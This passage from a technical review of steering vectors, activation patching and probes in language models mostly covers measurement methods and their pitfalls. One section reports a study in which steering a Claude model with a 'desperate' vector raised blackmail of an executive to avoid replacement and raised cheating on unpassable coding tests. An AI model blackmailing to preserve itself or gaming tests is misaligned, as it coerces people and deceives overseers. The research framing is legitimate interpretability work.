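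Late layers aren't best for every purpose. In Llama 2, the best layers for behaviors like sycophancy and refusal were less than halfway up, where later layers could still act on the vector. Billa's test requires a single correct next token, which these behaviors don't have. Hundia and colleagues' index is more suitable for them because it needs only contrasting examples.

In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic looked at those later responses directly. They describe two features that are both active when a Claude model answers that grass is green. Both respond to text about green and have similar direct effects on the output. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The features they feed into explain the difference. The first connects to features about naming colors, and the second connects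 to features for hexadecimal color codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see whether connections help in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by likely effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only texts that activate the features, it scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, but it suggests that direct effects are of little use for choosing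 between similar features, even if they help identify which concepts can be steered at all.

### Why a vector carries less than a patch

A patch inserts the full state from a matched prompt, whereas a steering vector adds the same vector to every state. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks through 16 words arranged either in a grid or in a ring. At the last word, they measured the average logit of its grid neighbors minus the average logit of its ring neighbors. An intervention on a ring prompt scores 1 if it brings this difference to its value on the matching grid prompt.

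| Intervention at the last position | Score |
|---|---|
| Patch at layer 16 | 0.598 |
| Patch at layer 26 | 0.860 |
| Patch at layer 30 | 0.987 |
| Grid-minus-ring vector, α = 1 | 0.087 |
| Grid-minus-ring vector, α = 5 | 0.449 |
| Random vector of equal length, α = 5 | 0.019 |
| Vector from shuffled labels, α = 5 | −0.006 |

The steering scores are averages over layers 20 to 28, so the patch at layer 26 is a fairer comparison than the one at layer 30, where success is nearly guaranteed. Neither a random vector nor one built from the same states with shuffled labels had much effect, which shows that the direction matters. But at α = 1, which moves a state by the average difference between grid and ring prompts, steering restored less than a tenth of the readout, and reaching 0.449 required α = 5.

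Averaging explains much of this gap. Suppose that changing from ring to grid moves the state by (1, 3) when the last word is "apple" and by (1, −3) when it is "chair". The first number is a general signal for the grid, and the second helps identify the particular neighbors. The average difference is (1, 0), so the vector keeps the general signal but loses the information about neighbors. If the readout adds the second number to the first for "apple" and subtracts it for "chair", a patch shifts the readout by 4 and the vector shifts it by only 1. Kowalyshyn and colleagues reach a similar interpretation. They found that steering had particular trouble raising predictions of neighbors that had not appeared next to the last word earlier in the prompt.

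### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A general signal can be enough when the target is a broad disposition rather than a particular word. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than those in most steering studies. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the residual states from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral conversations, to reduce unrelated information in the vectors.

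Sofroniew and colleagues first steered the model's stated preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and they converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. With these shifts, an activity would win about 77 percent of comparisons under "blissful" and 15 percent under "hostile" against one with the same original rating, instead of half. Across 35 emotions, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well its activation without steering predicted the model's preferences, so the vectors had roughly the effects that observation alone would suggest.

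The preference test used the logits of two answer letters, but the vectors also changed what the model did in free generation. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often it resorted to blackmail, with strengths given as a share of the typical residual length:

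| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 66% |

These effects are large for edits only 5 percent as long as the state. Opposite emotions also had opposite effects, which general disruption would not explain. Negative emotions did not all increase blackmail, since "sad" reduced it, as "happy" did. The experiment used an early version of the model because the final version recognized such scenarios as tests so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

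Steering with the same vectors changed how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the strength of "desperate" rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. The same increase in "calm" lowered it from about 65 to about 10 percent. The "desperate" vector directly promotes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt", yet in one transcript the steered model cheated without any visible sign of emotion. In that case at least, the vector seems to have worked mainly through later layers.

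A single rate can also hide what steering does. The "angry" vector increased the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At a strength of 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which the scoring did not count as blackmail, so the lower rate did not mean the model had become more cautious.

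## Measuring how reliably a steering vector works

A steering vector with a good average effect may work on nearly every prompt, or it may work strongly on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. Most tests of this consistency use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. The results depend heavily on the behavior, the wording of the prompt and the format of the test.

### Three measures

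In the usual test, the model gets a question with two answers, one of which shows the behavior. For input i and strength α, let m(i, α) be the logit difference in favor of that answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Three measures follow from it:

- The mean change at one strength is the average of m(i, α) − m(i, 0) over all inputs.
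- Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average of m(i, α) across strengths. If the strengths are symmetrical around zero, it equals the sum of α times that average, divided by the sum of α².
- The wrong-way share is the share of inputs whose own slope is negative. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable.

Here is an invented example with three inputs and three strengths.

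| Input | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Steerability and the mean change at α = 1 are both 1, but a third of the inputs move the wrong way. Steering also doesn't make the model show the behavior more often. The model picks the behavior's answer on inputs 2 and 3 without steering, and on inputs 1 and 2 with steering.

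Some studies average probabilities instead of logits. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses the probability of the answer that matches the behavior, counting only the two options. In the example, this average rises from 0.56 to 0.70, which looks like a solid gain but hides the result for the third input, as the average of the logits does.

The other two measures can also be misleading. A vector that increases the behavior at both positive and negative strengths can have a slope of zero despite its clear effect. The wrong-way share counts a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −3, so it is best to plot all the slopes.

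### Variation between inputs

Tan and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of questions, mostly about a model's personality and goals, and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On every set, the slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. On several sets, this happened for almost half the inputs. Sampling noise can't explain the variation, because a model's logits for a fixed prompt don't change from run to run.

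The multiple-choice format explains part of this. Tan and colleagues shuffled the answers so that each letter labeled the answer showing the behavior equally often, yet the vectors still worked better when that answer had a particular letter. The favored letter was B for one set of questions about accepting correction and A for another about self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", the models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes".

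Suppose a vector adds 1 logit to whichever answer shows the behavior, and also adds 1.5 logits to "A" whatever it stands for. The readout rises by 2.5 when the behavior's answer is A and falls by 0.5 when it is B. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is 1, as it should be, but half the inputs move the wrong way. Correcting for the unsteered model's preference for a letter doesn't help, because that preference affects the starting point and not the change.

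An experimenter can separate the two effects by asking every question in both orders and averaging the slopes. In this example each question would then have a slope of 1. Some of the unreliability in multiple-choice tests may therefore disappear in ordinary text, which has no answer letters. But the letters and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variance on only some of the sets, and left most of it unexplained on others.

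### Geometry that predicts reliability

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. No prompt type was clearly the best, although different types often produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behavior.

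Two properties of the training states did predict success. One is how closely the differences between paired states align across the training set. If the states in two pairs differ by (4, 1) and (4, −1), the steering vector is the average, (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. If they differ by (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.24. Both averages point the same way, but the second leaves out most of the difference between the states in each pair.

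The other property is how well the two groups of states separate along the steering vector, as measured by d′, the index used to choose layers. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that both properties predicted reliability across 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across sets of questions, and badly written questions could produce both scattered differences and weak steering. Steering can also fail when separation is good, as it did with the hallucination vector in Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures are still worth computing because they need only the states the experimenter has already saved.

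### New prompts, tasks and models

People usually apply a steering vector to prompts unlike those it came from. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Behaviors that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The slopes were lower on average after the change, but rank correlations don't reflect this because they compare only the order of the slopes.

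They also divided each vector's slope in a new setting by the slope of a vector built in that setting. If these slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, the transferred vector keeps 75 percent of the effect. Vectors tended to keep more of their effect when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. The correlation was weak, but if it holds, it is a problem for steering, which is usually meant to make a model do something it otherwise wouldn't.

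Changing the task can matter more than adding instructions. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using answers to short general questions. For each style, they picked the layer and strength that made the style strongest while keeping the text coherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten best styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplays, conditional sentences and third-person narration were among the ten worst.

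They then used the vectors to steer summaries and emails. Many styles weakened, especially in summaries, and second-person narration and headers transferred badly in both models. A different language model scored the summaries and emails than scored the short answers, so these comparisons mix a change of task with a change of judge. For example, tweet style was among the ten worst styles on the short questions but improved sharply on the new tasks, which may be due to a difference between the judges.

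Subbiah and colleagues also steered toward two styles at once. The table shows how much less strongly the styles were expressed, on average, than when each was steered alone, and how coherent the text was. Both measures use a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers counted text with a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

| How the vectors were combined | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
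|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing their overlap | 29 | 37 | 16 | 56 |
| Each at its own layer | 27 | 41 | 19 | 48 |
| Average, each at its own strength | 30 | 48 | 20 | 65 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40 | 97 | 26 | 95 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20 | 76 | 23 | 88 |

With four styles, most methods expressed them barely or not at all. For the averages of unit vectors, some of this follows from the arithmetic. Averaging four perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives each style a quarter of the strength and makes the whole edit half as long as a single vector. The shorter edit also explains why the text became more coherent as Subbiah and colleagues added styles. They suggest raising the strength with the number of vectors, but did not test this.

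The widest evidence on how reliably steering works across different models comes from *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It mainly studied two methods that compress a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector, and did not test difference-of-means vectors. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with ten worked examples, and the experimenter adds it to the model's state on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole state taken from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the state in the new prompt.

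The aim is to match the accuracy the model reaches with five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task came close.

| Method | At least half of that accuracy | At least 90 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The second row is an upper estimate because it uses the best of 64 settings at every layer on a test of only 50 word pairs. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, so the failures are concentrated in smaller models.

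Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one to make answers more factual. The original study had tested it only on the first Llama family. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and from 23 to 26 percent for Pythia. Accuracy did not change for five of the eight other models and fell for three.

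Tan and colleagues were more hopeful about difference-of-means vectors. The behaviors that were easy to steer were largely the same in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so they attribute steerability mostly to the set of questions. Two models are weak evidence for that, and the DoLa results are a good reason to test a vector method on several model families.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

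Even a reliable steering vector may work less well than prompting. In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method, and the margin was much wider on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B. The score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, which follows instructions better, while the difference of means stayed at 0.24 and ReFT-r1, the best steering method, fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

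Wu and colleagues tested steering fairly by trying 14 strengths for each concept, choosing the best on half of the instructions and reporting its score on the other half. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an instruction or a vector loses its effect sooner in a long conversation.

Sparse autoencoder features have since come close to LoRA's score. Jørgensen and Hansen got this result by matching features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". This doesn't quite show that the features are as good as LoRA, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark, which used different and often more obscure concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the original ones, so the new labels may be easier. However, the features came much closer to prompting in how well the text included the concept, which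 easier labels alone would not explain. Prompting still scored higher overall.

### Multiple choice and free text

In a November 2026 study, Raj tested whether steering vectors that pass multiple-choice tests also work in free generation, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on validation questions, with a limit on lost capability, and then kept them fixed. On new questions, the average gain in the probability of the behavior's answer over 109 settings was 0.124, almost the same as the 0.125 in validation.

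Raj then had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behavior, with no indication of which answers had been steered.

| Behavior | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

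Only the sycophancy scores are in the right order. The refusal vector could reduce refusals but not increase them, even though the unsteered score left plenty of room for an increase. Hallucination rose slightly whether Raj steered toward it or away from it, so a line through its three scores would be flat. The rise is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of the control that the multiple-choice scores suggested.

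The answer format seems to matter more here than the choice of questions. Raj also tested the same hallucination vectors on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which had not been used to build or tune them. In seven of eight cases the models moved in the intended direction, each time by more than chance would explain. The vectors generalized to new questions but not to free text. Choosing between two answers requires only one token, while in free text the model has to produce the false claim itself and the vector acts on every token it writes.

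### Errors by the judge

Free text has no single logit to measure, so nearly all these studies use a language model to score it. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that the AxBench judge gave a concept score of 0 even though they were about the concept or something very close to it. A concept score of 0 makes the text's overall score 0 too. They also had a small group of students rate texts. The students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge on some criteria, but the trial was too small to show whether the judge favors particular methods.

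A judge's errors can also go unnoticed when the same judge helps build a vector and then scores it. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, one judge filtered the examples used to make the vectors, helped choose the layer and strength, and scored the results. If such a judge mistakes exclamation marks for emotion, the experimenter will build a vector for exclamation marks and report that it produces emotion. Earlier work had compared that judge's ratings with people's for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but not for rhyme or podcast style. Raj hid the steering condition from the judge, which prevents one kind of bias, but did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

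An easy precaution is to have people score a sample of outputs from each condition, including the unsteered one, and compare their scores with the automated judge's. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary text may still mis-score the odd text that strong steering produces.

### What steering costs

In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made the models follow the instruction less well, for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept also became less noticeable in the text beyond a certain strength.

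Raj used the standard tests MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense) to measure how much steering reduced capabilities. Raj accepted a steering strength only if the lower confidence bound of the change in accuracy stayed within a set limit on all three tests. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction had no useful strength. Of the other 24, only 9 kept both the behavior and the capabilities on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 kept both, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

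The figure for the 1-point limit probably makes steering look worse than it is. Suppose a vector changes whether the model is right on 6 percent of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. This causes no net loss of accuracy, but the standard error of the change is √(0.06/1,500), or 0.63 points. The lower confidence bound is therefore more than 1 point below zero, and the vector fails. Testing against a 1-point limit requires many more questions.

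Edits that passed these tests still damaged other abilities. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly the model predicts it, rose by 6.6 percent, and by more for stronger edits. The three protected tests only require the model to choose an answer, while GSM8K requires it to write out several steps. The protected tests may therefore miss damage that builds up over a long text. Raj used only 64 of the GSM8K problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average loss is hard to dismiss.

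In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers were unfinished after 4,096 tokens when Raj steered away from refusal, as were 5 of 24 when Raj steered toward hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts from the scores above in all three conditions. This keeps the comparison balanced, but it also removes the prompts on which steering did the most damage, so anyone who reports such scores should also report the number of unfinished answers.

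### Where steering works, and recent improvements

In Raj's study, steering worked most reliably for sycophancy. Vectors built from questions about either politics or language research moved the models in the right direction on the other topic in 14 of 16 cases, though the effect was often much smaller. Subbiah and colleagues' results suggest that steering also works well for styles that affect a whole text and that models already use often, such as formal tone. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also worked in free generation, so some of the problems in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

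Disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effects either. Raj compared the steering vectors with three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to change predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. On average, all three had almost no effect on the target behavior.

Several methods from 2026 try to keep the effect while reducing the damage. Raj mentions GAPS, which controls the edit separately for each dimension of the state and reportedly achieves a better balance between behavior and capability. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation of the damage, for vectors added to the queries of attention heads rather than to the residual stream.

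Adding a vector r to a query changes the head's score for each token by an amount proportional to the dot product of r with that token's key. The attention weights change only if some scores change more than others. Suppose a head scores two tokens, an important one at 3 and an unimportant one at 0, so the important one gets 95 percent of the attention. If steering lowers the important token's score by 1 and raises the other's by 1, the important token's share drops to 73 percent.

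Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens in a context of about 250 typically receive 80 percent of a head's attention, and that stronger steering draws more attention away from them. Blocking all changes in attention protected the model's other abilities but removed most of the steering effect. Their method, SKOP, therefore removes only the parts of the vector that move attention from the most-attended tokens to the rest, and only in the heads where this happens most. It reduced the loss of other abilities by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept over 95 percent of the steering effect. A vector in the residual stream also changes keys, values and MLP outputs, so the same correction would remove only part of the damage there.

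## Why a shifted readout may leave the generated text unchanged

An intervention can shift a logit difference or a probe's output on every prompt and still leave the model's answer unchanged, word for word. Sometimes the edit is too small to change which token ranks highest. In other cases it changes something the model doesn't use when generating text, or it changes a sentence and the text then returns to its original course. A stronger edit solves the first problem but may not solve the other two, so an experimenter with a null result needs to know which problem occurred.

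### The margin between tokens

Under greedy decoding, an edit changes the next token only if it changes which token has the highest logit. Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 below the logit for "Paris", and an edit raises it by 1. Counting only these two tokens, the probability of "Rome" rises from 1.8 to 4.7 percent. Measuring the logits would show a clear effect, but the model would still write "Paris". This happened with Makelov and colleagues' MLP patch, which nearly halved the logit difference but flipped few answers.

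With sampling, the model would write "Rome" about once in 21 tries instead of once in 56. If the same choice came up 50 times in a text and each draw were independent, the chance of at least one "Rome" would rise from about 60 to 91 percent. Real draws aren't independent, because "Rome", once written, becomes part of the input for everything after it. Even so, an edit with almost no visible effect on the next token can change a long text.

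The sampling settings can also remove the effect of an edit. Temperature divides all the logits before they are converted to probabilities. Top-p sampling then keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to p. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, ran an agent with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With those settings, a gap of 3 logits becomes 5, so "Paris" gets over 99 percent of the probability and top-p sampling discards "Rome". "Rome" could be sampled only if the original gap were below about 1.8 logits. Whether an edit changes the text can therefore depend on which sampling settings a laboratory uses.

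*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows how abruptly text can change once an edit is strong enough. Gemma 2-2B-it wraps its data in Markdown code markers whenever it is asked for JSON, a structured data format. The researchers subtracted the unembedding vector of the code marker from that of the opening brace and added the result in layers 20 to 25. The model always used the markers at strengths below 2.5 and never used them above 3.5. The vector's direct effect on the logits grows steadily with its strength, so a logit difference would have shown an effect well before the text changed.

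An experimenter can check for this by recording the margin on each prompt before the edit. If the typical margin is 4 and the edit shifts it by 1, unchanged text is no evidence that the model ignores the edited state.

### Directions that detect without controlling

Galeone and colleagues contrast the format result with a case of perfect detection but poor control. They asked the same model questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and matching questions about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups without error from layer 5 onward, yet the model made up an answer to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities.

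One of their detecting directions was the difference of means between invented and real entities. They built another from the output vocabulary by subtracting the average unembedding vector of confident opening words ("The", "Paris") from that of cautious ones ("Unfortunately", "There"). They built the direction meant to control the behavior in the same way, using words that open a refusal, such as "cannot", and words that open a compliant answer, such as "Yes".

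| Detecting direction | Cosine with the refusal direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.06 | Fewer refusals, more made-up answers |
| Cautious minus confident words | 0.12 | Made-up answers fall from about 70 to 40 percent |

With a cosine of 0.12, a vector of length 15 along the detecting direction moves the state by only 1.8 along the refusal direction. Two random directions in a state of this width typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. Galeone and colleagues found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and suggest that the pattern reflects how language models work in general.

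The word lists could explain much of that consistency. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all unembedding vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The paper's title fits only some of the results. The difference of means failed as a control. So did a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to unknown names, which had no effect on refusals even when amplified 50 times. But the direction built from cautious words worked fairly well.

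A probe that detects a feature well can steer it poorly, because much of the probe's direction may serve only to cancel noise. Suppose a state has two numbers, (f + 3n, n), where f is 1 for an invented entity and 0 for a real one, and n varies between prompts for unrelated reasons. The first number alone is a noisy detector, but subtracting three times the second recovers f exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −3). If later layers use only the first number, adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction changes that number by 0.32, while adding one of the same length along the difference of means, (1, 0), changes it by 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this gap a read/write dissociation and traces it to early steering work, where the difference of means steered better than a classifier's weights.

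This cannot be the whole explanation for Galeone and colleagues' result, because their difference of means failed too. They argue that the last layers make little use of the information. In the final layer, the part of the state outside the detecting direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it, and mainly promoted repeating the entity's name. When they removed the part along the detecting direction, the model still predicted "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia", with almost the same probability. But the imbalance was even greater for real entities, so it doesn't explain why the model goes wrong on invented ones in particular.

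They also turned the detecting direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction, which raised its cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. On new questions about obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent. On subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", they rose from 13 to 60 percent. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But they did not test the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80 and 90 percent refusals, compared with 60 percent without steering. The improvement may therefore come from steering at this strength rather than from the rotation.

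Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the direction that detects a behavior and the direction that controls it does not predict whether the behavior is steerable. They built a detector for the JSON format from a difference of means, and it was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls the format, even though the format is very easy to control. Detection and control had seemed perfectly aligned only because the researchers had used one vector for both. They also found that many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same thing, so there is no single angle to measure. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refuses all the prompts about invented entities without any steering.

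The two behaviors did differ in whether the controlling direction also worked as a detector. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the format direction scored about 1 and the refusal direction about 0.7. This comparison covers only two behaviors, and it requires already having a controlling direction.

Good detection also did not reliably predict successful steering across models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event comes next in a story, then steered along a probe's direction to produce more or fewer social events. Of the four models tested, a Gemma model had the best probe results, but steering it failed. Steering worked in both directions in an OLMo model, where activations had the largest advantage over predictors that used only the text. This advantage may predict steering success better than probe accuracy does, since a probe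 can score well by recovering what is obvious from the text. But the comparison covers two models, with 30 stories per condition at each steering strength, and other settings might have worked in Gemma.

### A readout off the path to the action

Sun and Kazakov looked for a relation between the tool calls of an agent, a model that works by calling software tools. In their main setting, Qwen3-32B handles customer requests for a simulated shop. One call might look up a customer and return an ID, which a later call uses to find an order. Sun and Kazakov trained a linear probe to predict whether one call's output supplies an argument of a later call. Given the residual states just after the two calls, the probe scored 0.869 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. A probe given only the order and number of the calls scored 0.792, so the states contained some additional information about the dependency.

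To test whether the model uses this information, Sun and Kazakov found 80 pairs of runs that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one dependency. They replaced the state after the earlier call with the state from the other run, then measured the result in three ways.

Sun and Kazakov first recomputed the probe's output from the patched state. At layer 57 of 64, the output moved toward its value in the donor run in 97.5 percent of pairs. This proves very little about the model, because replacing a state h with the donor state h′ changes the output of a linear probe with weights w by exactly w·(h′ − h). If the probe separates the two kinds of state, its output has to move toward the donor value. No later layer is involved, and they calculated the shift from saved states without running the model again. They acknowledge that the output moves "nearly by construction".

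The second measurement is more informative because it applies the probe at a later call, where nothing had been replaced. A shift there means that later computation carried the change forward. With the patch at layer 57, the probe's output moved toward the donor in 87.5 percent of pairs, with an average shift of 0.0082 across all pairs. With the patch at layer 41, it moved away from the donor by 0.0113. In Llama-3.3-70B, the output also moved toward the donor for late layers and away from it for an earlier one.

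Even this evidence is shaky. In both models, the first measurement was exactly zero at layer 0, as it should be if the states there are embeddings of the same token. Patching one with the other should then change nothing downstream. Yet the second measurement gave an average shift of 0.080 at layer 0 in Llama, nearly as large as the 0.084 at layer 60 that Sun and Kazakov count as evidence. The interval for layer 0 includes zero, but the shift should be exactly zero on every pair. Rounding, an indexing error or some other difference between the runs must be adding noise.

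The third measurement was the agent's next tool call. In both models, it never changed to the donor run's call. The likelihood of the donor's call also stayed about the same, which rules out the explanation that the edit made that call more likely, but not by enough to change the agent's choice.

The model may not need the patched state to make the next call. The customer's ID is still in the earlier tool output, and attention heads can copy it from there. The state just after the call may summarize how the calls depend on each other without carrying the ID to the next call. Testing this would require patching the tool output.

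The null result covers only a few layers. Sun and Kazakov report the effect on the next call for patches at layers 0 and 57 of Qwen's 64 layers and layer 78 of Llama's 80. After layer 57 in Qwen or layer 78 in Llama, few layers remain in which later tokens can use the new information. The researchers do not report this test for middle layers, even though the probe worked well from layer 14 onward. They are right to limit their conclusion to representation, since the experiment doesn't rule out that the dependency information has an influence at other layers.

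### Effects that last only a few words

An intervention can also change the text exactly as intended and still leave the model's conclusion unchanged. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning about several named candidates before choosing one. In one of several interventions, when the model was about to write candidate B's name, they replaced its layer 20 state with the state from just before it named candidate C in the same text.

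| Replacement state | Next name is C | Next name is B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before C's name | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position in the same text | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the model was about to name, not just on the disturbance. But the final answer changed in only two of 397 cases (0.5 percent), compared with one (0.3 percent) without an intervention.

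Han and colleagues point out that the large effect on the next name is not surprising, because the full state just before a word has to contain most of what the model needs to write that word. The effect on the answer may be small because the puzzle and the earlier reasoning are still in the context, so the model can work out the answer again. Another possible explanation is that the model would go on to reject both B and C, in which case exchanging them would not change its conclusion. Han and colleagues stress that the experiment was exploratory and that they set no limit in advance for what would count as no effect. Two changes in 397 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent.

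A probe trained to predict the final decision may similarly detect only the next word. On the same puzzles, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict the final answer. Its accuracy was 18 percent, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39 percent four tokens before, and 86 percent one token before. At points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, a probe for the next name was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a probe for the final answer. A researcher who shifts a probe's output just before the answer might therefore be shifting a representation of the next word, and should expect only that word to change.

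This pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions after thinking at length. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option the model would mention, with probes beating their baselines by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference reversed the result. They did not repeat the swap in this setting, so we don't know whether a patch there would have changed the answer.

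Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, ran into a similar problem when they tried to make a reasoning model stop sooner. Such models often continue for hundreds of tokens after reaching an answer. Qi and Jiang pruned about 30 percent of the weights from Qwen3-8B and searched its last eight layers for MLP activations that kept the model going after a correct answer. They measured the stop margin, which is the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. Ablating the selected activations raised this margin by 12.9 logits more than ablating random ones.

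This local effect is large, but edits kept in place throughout generation did not reliably shorten the text. When Qi and Jiang protected whole neurons from pruning, the reasoning grew by 170 tokens per prompt. They then changed which individual weights the pruning removed. This shortened the text by 173 tokens per prompt on 128 prompts, but by only 18 in a new test on 512. The interval for the second result ran from 61 tokens longer to 98 tokens shorter, and the edit did no better than a random exchange of weights.

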